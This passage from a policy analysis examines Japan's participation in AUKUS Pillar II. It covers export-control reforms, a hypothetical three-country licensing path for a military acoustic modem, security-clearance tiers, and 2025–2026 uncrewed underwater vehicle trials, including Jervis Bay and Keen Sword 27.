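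Weapons still face stricter rules: only countries that have an equipment transfer agreement with Japan can receive them, and ministers on the National Security Council must consider each case. Japan had such agreements with 17 countries in April 2026, including all three AUKUS members, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Revision of the Defense Equipment and Technology Transfer System* (2026). Japan defines a weapon as something meant to kill, wound or destroy directly. That would include a UUV built to deliver explosives, but presumably not one that only carries sonar.

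The April reform changes less for Pillar II than it appears to, because Japan could already share parts and technology, and joint research counted as joint development. ATLA did not need the reform for its simulator project with Australia. The reform will matter if a project succeeds and one of the partners wants to buy the resulting product from a Japanese factory.

More changes may come by the end of 2026. The government is considering new provisions on production capacity and on research planned with exports in mind from the start, according to an Asahi Shimbun report relayed in Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). It might also delete a passage in the preamble about Japan's policy against nuclear weapons and its promise not to become a threatening military power. Sources told Kyodo news agency that the plan seemed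 to reflect the need to develop equipment jointly with allies, according to Kommersant's *Kyodo* (2026). Some in the ruling party have doubts about the preamble, so the deletion is far from certain.

### A hypothetical example: one modem, three countries

Suppose a Japanese company makes a military acoustic modem around a circuit board from an American supplier, and the Australian navy wants to fit the modem to one of its UUVs. The board is on the US Munitions List but is unclassified, fairly cheap and not "significant military equipment". The modem counts as defence equipment under Japanese rules.

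1. The board goes from the United States to Japan. The American supplier needs a licence from DDTC, unless a cooperative agreement between the two governments covers the work. The application has to name the country where the board will finally be used. If everyone already knows that this is Australia, DDTC can consider the whole route at once.

2. The modem goes from Japan to Australia. Japan's economy ministry decides whether to license the export. If Japan has never approved anything similar, the National Security Council's board normally discusses it first, although the guidelines make an exception for test parts that would contribute very little to the recipient. ATLA is the Ministry of Defense's contact point in these discussions, according to Japan's National Security Council's *Implementation Guidelines for the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment* (2026), and does not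 issue the licence. Australia would usually have to promise to ask Japan before passing the modem on.

3. The American board leaves Japan inside the modem. If the first licence named only Japan, the exporter has to deal with DDTC again. Under the re-export rules in eCFR, it can skip prior approval for a component like this one if the modem goes to the Australian government and the original licence does not forbid it. It then has 30 days to notify DDTC. This waiver does not extend to private buyers. If the Japanese company ships the modem straight to the firm building the UUV, it will probably need DDTC's written approval first.

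4. Australian engineers install the modem. The Japanese engineers will want to know about the vehicle's power supply, its noise and its software. Australia has to permit the release of any of this information that it controls, and DDTC has to agree too if the information came from the United States under ITAR.

5. Australia wants to give the modem to Britain. The AUKUS exemption may now cover the American board, provided that both sides are eligible and the board is not on the excluded list. Japan still has to consent to the transfer of the modem.

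The AUKUS exemption has no effect until the last step, where the Japanese consent rule interferes with it. None of these permissions looks especially hard to get for a friendly navy's modem, but three governments may have to give them on different timetables, and a change of plan can send the company back to an earlier step.

### The two-tier argument

Australia, Britain and the United States are still trying to align their export controls, cyber security standards and security clearances. In the United States Studies Centre's December 2025 report, Tom Corben warned that if they create a distinct AUKUS standard, Japan could end up in a second tier except in narrow "bubbles", where special rules apply to a single project.

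This has already happened for export licences, and there are arguably more than two tiers. Australia and Britain have the broad exemption. Canada has a narrower one, along with faster licensing. Japan has neither, though it gets some privileges that most countries lack, such as the waiver in step 3 above.

The split between the AUKUS members and Japan is less advanced for security clearances, but there are signs of it. Under one US exemption, Australian and British citizens who also hold another nationality can receive classified American items if they have a SECRET-level clearance from any of the three AUKUS governments, but a Japanese clearance does not qualify. If the three governments accept each other's clearances for all Pillar II work, an engineer cleared in Australia could move between projects, while one cleared in Japan would need new arrangements each time.

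Corben also offered a more hopeful view, that Japan's growing role in Pillar II is a sign that Australia and the United States increasingly trust it to protect sensitive information. The two views are compatible, because governments can trust a partner with one project and still keep it outside the general rules. But Japan's involvement so far has mostly been about connecting vehicles, which is fairly weak evidence that they trust it with the most sensitive material.

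*Optimal Partner* (Wu, 2025) argues more confidently that Japan's long alliance with the United States and its experience with projects such as GCAP make it a safe choice, and that GCAP procedures could help Washington reform ITAR. But it does not discuss the reported Chinese intrusion or Japan's clearance system, which were the reasons for the doubts. The United States is also not part of GCAP, so the programme mainly shows what Britain and Italy will accept.

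Japan first tried to work with the United States on that fighter. Gregg Rubinstein of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another contributor to the United States Studies Centre report, writes that years of talks broke down over American limits on technology transfer and Japan's insistence on running the programme itself. Japan then joined Britain and Italy. The breakdown suggests that better secrecy laws would not have been enough, because Japan wanted control over the aircraft and American rules are designed to keep American technology under Washington's control.

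Rubinstein argues that Japan and Australia should show "a substantive equivalence" with American practice in areas like export control and information security, without copying American structures. AUKUS itself offers a good precedent. Congress asked for comparable rather than identical export controls, and the three members still keep separate lists of excluded technologies because their laws differ. Japan could reasonably ask to be held to the same test.

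How much the second tier hinders Japan depends on what Japan wants from Pillar II. A bubble is adequate for a sea trial that lasts a few weeks and involves a known set of equipment and people. It would be much more awkward for a UUV payload that several navies buy, repair and upgrade over twenty years, because each new supplier, user or design change could need fresh permission.

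## Sea trials and the narrowing of Pillar II, 2025 to 2026

Japan first took an active part in a Pillar II trial on 16 and 17 July 2025, when it joined Australia, Britain and the United States in Jervis Bay, New South Wales, to test underwater acoustic communication. The trial was part of the Maritime Big Play series and took place during Talisman Sabre, a large exercise that Australia and the United States host. Japan had only observed the series before, in October 2024, according to the joint statement that Japan's Ministry of Defense and its Australian and American counterparts issued that November.

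### Jervis Bay, July 2025

The exercise was meant to evaluate the interoperability of the four countries' maritime autonomous systems, according to *Japan's participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025). Australia's Department of Defence (2025) reported that the four countries used sound to give a UUV its tasks. None of the Japanese, Australian or British announcements identified the vehicle's owner, the modem that sent the orders, the transmission distance, or the share of messages that arrived. The announcements therefore show that Japan helped test sending orders to a UUV by sound, but not that a Japanese operator commanded a foreign vehicle or that a foreign operator commanded a Japanese one.

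Accounts of the trial differ on who took part from Japan. Japan's Ministry of Defense named only itself in English but added the Self-Defense Forces in its Japanese release. Majumdar (2025) credited the Self-Defense Forces alone in *Japan joins AUKUS partners to enhance underwater communications for unmanned systems*. ATLA presented the trial on its own poster, under the names of its office for international technology cooperation and a Naval Systems Research Center laboratory at Iwakuni that evaluates uncrewed vehicles. The photographs include a UUV, an acoustic modem, measuring instruments and a display of equipment for the AUKUS visitors. ATLA's engineers therefore very probably did much of the Japanese technical work. They were still analysing the results when ATLA made the poster.

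Japan has its own UUVs to connect. *Japan kicks off participation in AUKUS Pillar II with underwater drone tests* (Bell, 2025) mentions the OZZ-5, a minehunting vehicle that the defence ministry's research institute developed before becoming part of ATLA, and the OZZ-100, for which IHI won a contract worth about 37 billion yen in 2024. The OZZ-5 should fit aboard the Mogami-class frigate, the Japanese type that Australia chose in August 2025. If Australia ever put Japanese UUVs on those ships, a shared way of communicating with the vehicles would become an everyday need.

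At Talisman Sabre, operators at a centre in Australia controlled Excalibur, a 12-metre British UUV, while it was submerged in British waters more than 10,000 miles away. They also handed control back to Britain from Jervis Bay. Japan did not take part in this demonstration, which Royal Navy (2025) attributed to Australia, Britain and the United States. The Royal Navy wrote that the AUKUS nations "also separately worked with Japan" on acoustic communication.

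Handing over control of a vehicle requires more than sending it a message. Operators in two control rooms must never both think they are in command, or both think the other is. Normally the receiving station has to confirm that it is ready, the vehicle has to accept the new controller, and the old controller has to give up control, in an order that still works if a message is lost. Both sides also need software that can control the same vehicle. The published accounts do not indicate that Japan tried such a handover.

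### The summer drone launch and the exercise that followed

Japan took part in at least one more Maritime Big Play activity that year. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) reported that over the summer the AUKUS partners and Japan had tested a secure communications link for launching an uncrewed aircraft from thousands of kilometres away. The aircraft then collected targeting data. Australia's Department of Defence (2026) confirmed that Japan had joined an activity in August. The two were probably the same event, although neither government linked them.

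In principle, this was a more sensitive test than the one in Jervis Bay, because targeting data can be used to aim weapons and also reveals how well the sensor performs. Sharing it with Japan would suggest a fair degree of trust. However, the Royal Navy wrote only that the data strengthened the "situational awareness" of all four countries, without specifying how much of it Japan received or in what form. It named no Japanese organisation, so ATLA's role, if any, is unknown.

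Starting in late 2025, Australia led a larger Maritime Big Play exercise on its east coast, with more than 200 people and about 30 systems. Participants hit a target with the OWL-B, an Australian one-way attack drone, and tested new payloads on Speartooth, a large Australian uncrewed underwater vehicle. The Australian department listed participants from only the three AUKUS countries.

### The turn to payloads

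The three defence ministers met at the Pentagon on 11 December 2025 and agreed to look for ways to speed up Pillar II projects, "with particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting* (2025). They did not mention Japan, but the omission means little on its own because their statement was only a few paragraphs long and named no Pillar II project.

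The Royal Navy's plans for 2026 are better evidence. It listed three priorities for Maritime Big Play:

- a shared approach to the software that commands uncrewed craft
- a common baseline for autonomy
- a test environment in which the partners can simulate real operations

It described all of these as work for the three AUKUS nations, whose goal was a "cohesive trilateral fleet" of uncrewed systems. If they agree on the command software among themselves, Japan may later have to adapt its vehicles to their standard.

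The ministers narrowed Pillar II further in Singapore on 30 May 2026, when they announced its first signature project. The partners will develop payloads and "enabling systems" for their UUVs, with delivery starting in 2027, according to the statement printed in Naval News. A payload is the equipment a UUV carries for a mission, such as a sonar, a jammer or a mine. The ministers listed uses including protecting seabed infrastructure, moving supplies, strikes and anti-submarine warfare, so they narrowed the type of equipment more than its purpose.

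The three countries will fit payloads to their separate UUVs rather than build a common vehicle. Australia is acquiring the Ghost Shark, Britain has Excalibur, and the United States can draw on the Dive-XL, a relative of the Ghost Shark. The payloads should work across all the partners' UUVs, according to Australia's Department of Defence (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Launches First Pillar II Signature Project in Undersea Autonomy* describes two phases. First, each country makes payloads for a different kind of task, which the others can fit to their own craft. Later, the countries develop and produce new payloads together. This order makes sense because of the deadline and because John Healey, Britain's defence secretary, acknowledged in Singapore that the partners had talked too much and delivered too little.

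Swapping payloads can be difficult. Suppose a British sonar section with a volume of half a cubic metre has to go into an Australian UUV. Seawater weighs about 1,025 kg per cubic metre, so the section displaces about 512 kg of water. If the section weighs 600 kg, its weight exceeds its buoyancy by nearly 90 kg, and the engineers must add foam or remove something else while keeping the vehicle level. The section also has to match the vehicle's mountings, power supply and software, and must not make it noisier.

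All this requires each country to tell the others a good deal about the inside of its vehicles. Pillar II's main undersea effort has therefore moved from the work that was easiest to open to Japan towards work that raises more of the secrecy and export problems.

The May statement doesn't mention Japan either. British and Australian ministers met in London in June and repeated the 2027 target. The *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) also leaves Japan out of its passages on Pillar II. None of these statements withdrew the 2024 offer to Japan, and I would be wary of concluding that Japan has been excluded. But the partners now have a deadline for a project designed for three countries, which probably leaves less time for a fourth.

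### Hawaii and San Diego, 2026

In July 2026 Australia and the United States tested Pillar II equipment off Hawaii during RIMPAC, a 34-country exercise. Australia's Department of Defence (2026) described Australian and American personnel searching part of the seabed with underwater vehicles and connecting the two countries' acoustic communication systems. One of the devices was Rock Lobster, an underwater acoustic relay that the American company L3Harris developed with the Australian navy and DSTG. The department mentioned no British or Japanese personnel but counted the work as AUKUS.

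Maritime Big Play moved to southern California in October. *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) named the United States, Britain and Australia as the countries running the trials. *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (Newsroom America, 2026), which reproduced a British government text, also mentions innovators from only those three countries. There is no public sign that Japan joined or observed. It could have sent observers quietly, but in 2024 the partners were quick to publicise its presence.

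Two British companies showed products at San Diego that relate closely to Japan's interests. SEA showed a tool that uses environmental data and acoustic models to predict how well underwater communication will work. ATLA and DSTG are studying much the same problem with their connected simulators. DAS showed software that lets a group of underwater vehicles divide tasks among themselves with less direction from a command centre.

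### The route without Britain

On 2 May 2024, less than a month after the AUKUS announcement about Japan, the defence ministers of Australia, Japan and the United States signed a separate research and testing arrangement in Hawaii. It works like the arrangements Japan already had with each of the other two countries. According to the *United States-Japan-Australia Trilateral Defense Ministers' Meeting (TDMM) 2024 Joint Statement* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2024), the three countries planned to discuss composite aerospace materials, autonomous systems and collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft that fly and fight alongside crewed ones.

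By November 2024, the ministers could report only "steady progress of discussion" on the aircraft, which had seemed the obvious place for AI, and a commitment to find opportunities. The first project, signed in March 2026, was on composites. It came 22 months after the three-government arrangement, whereas the first project under Japan's similar arrangement with Australia took seven months. Three governments have more to agree on than two, and the choice of subject may also have contributed to the delay.

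Modern military aircraft use composites, such as carbon fibre in resin, because they are strong and light. A knock can separate the layers inside while leaving the surface almost unmarked, so engineers need to know how such damage starts and spreads. Under the new project, the three countries produce and share test data and compare it with American software's predictions, according to Australia's Department of Defence (2026). If the predictions are reliable, engineers can replace some expensive physical tests with simulations when they certify an aircraft. The project does not develop AI or autonomy, though it may well help whoever builds uncrewed combat aircraft later. ATLA is the natural candidate to take part for Japan because it is responsible for defence research, but the Australian announcement does not name a Japanese agency.

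The trilateral channel seems to have a firmer place in Japanese policy than AUKUS does. *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)*, a March 2026 paper from Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists the country's small-group partnerships. It includes the one with Australia and the United States and the fighter programme with Britain and Italy, but leaves out AUKUS. The ministry had not lost interest, though, since its April budget summary included the Jervis Bay trial among its examples of progress with uncrewed systems.

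### Keen Sword 27, link by link

The most detailed account of a Japanese UUV working with foreign systems comes from outside AUKUS. In autumn 2026, Australia, Japan and the United States ran an experiment in Japan during Keen Sword 27. Keen Sword began as a Japanese-American exercise, and in November 2024 the three defence ministers had promised to give Australia a larger role in it. Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026) traces the message through the network:

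1. A Japanese Remus 620 UUV sent its position to Australia's Rock Lobster node.
2. Rock Lobster passed the position to an American gateway.
3. The gateway relayed it to an American ground station.
4. A command travelled back through the network to the UUV.

The first link was almost certainly acoustic, since Rock Lobster is an acoustic relay. A gateway usually sits at the surface and turns sound into radio signals. That would explain how the message reached land, but the magazine does not describe this step.

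A position report and the command sent in reply must each cross all three links, making six crossings. If each link delivers 95 per cent of messages and failures are independent, the chance that both get through is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. Allowing each link one retry raises the figure to about 98 per cent but adds delay. The three countries showed that a message could make the round trip, but they did not publish how often it did, how long it took, or how the UUV responded to the command.

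The equipment was also less varied than the participation of three countries would suggest. The American company HII makes the Remus 620, and another American company, L3Harris, helped create Rock Lobster. This does not diminish the connection itself, but connecting a Japanese-designed UUV, such as the OZZ-5, would better test whether Japan's own technology is compatible.

Captain Nakashima Junta of Japan's Joint Staff, which serves all the Self-Defense Forces, called it the first trilateral "warfighting experiment" of its kind in Japan. DSTG took part for Australia. The magazine credits the military side and does not mention ATLA, AUKUS or the 2024 research arrangement, though ATLA may have helped with the vehicle or its modem.

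Rock Lobster was used as AUKUS equipment off Hawaii in July and as trilateral equipment in Japan a few months later. The governments therefore seem able to carry at least some hardware and experience from one framework to the other, even when they keep the two formally separate. This may be a more practical way for Japan to benefit from Pillar II than being invited to each AUKUS exercise.

### How much of it was AI

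As far as the public record shows, these trials tested very little AI. In Jervis Bay the partners tested a way of giving instructions to a UUV. At Keen Sword they sent a position and a command. In the summer drone trial they tested a secure link and collected data, and the Royal Navy did not mention AI when it described the trial. The vehicles presumably had some software to steer themselves, but nobody reported testing how well it made decisions.

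The three AUKUS members tested AI among themselves. During Talisman Sabre 2025 they ran their shared sonobuoy algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft for the first time. They also used AI and autonomous vehicles in the air, on land and at sea to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing. In March 2026 they tested uncrewed aircraft and data sharing at a British army experiment on Salisbury Plain. Australia's Department of Defence mentions Japan in its list of Pillar II achievements only in connection with acoustic communication.

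The task-sharing software at San Diego illustrates how autonomous vehicles use communication to divide work. Suppose UUV A is 2 km from one search area and 3 km from another, while UUV B is 3 km from the first and 8 km from the second. If A takes the nearer area, B has to travel 8 km and the pair cover 10 km in total. If A takes the farther area, they cover 6 km. To find the better plan, the vehicles have to share their positions and then agree on which area each will search.

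The Japanese Remus sent a position at Keen Sword, so the communication trials supply something that cooperating vehicles need. But the work with Japan did not include the step in which software weighs the options and chooses one. Japan's closest underwater work to that step is its bilateral research with the United States on avoiding obstacles.
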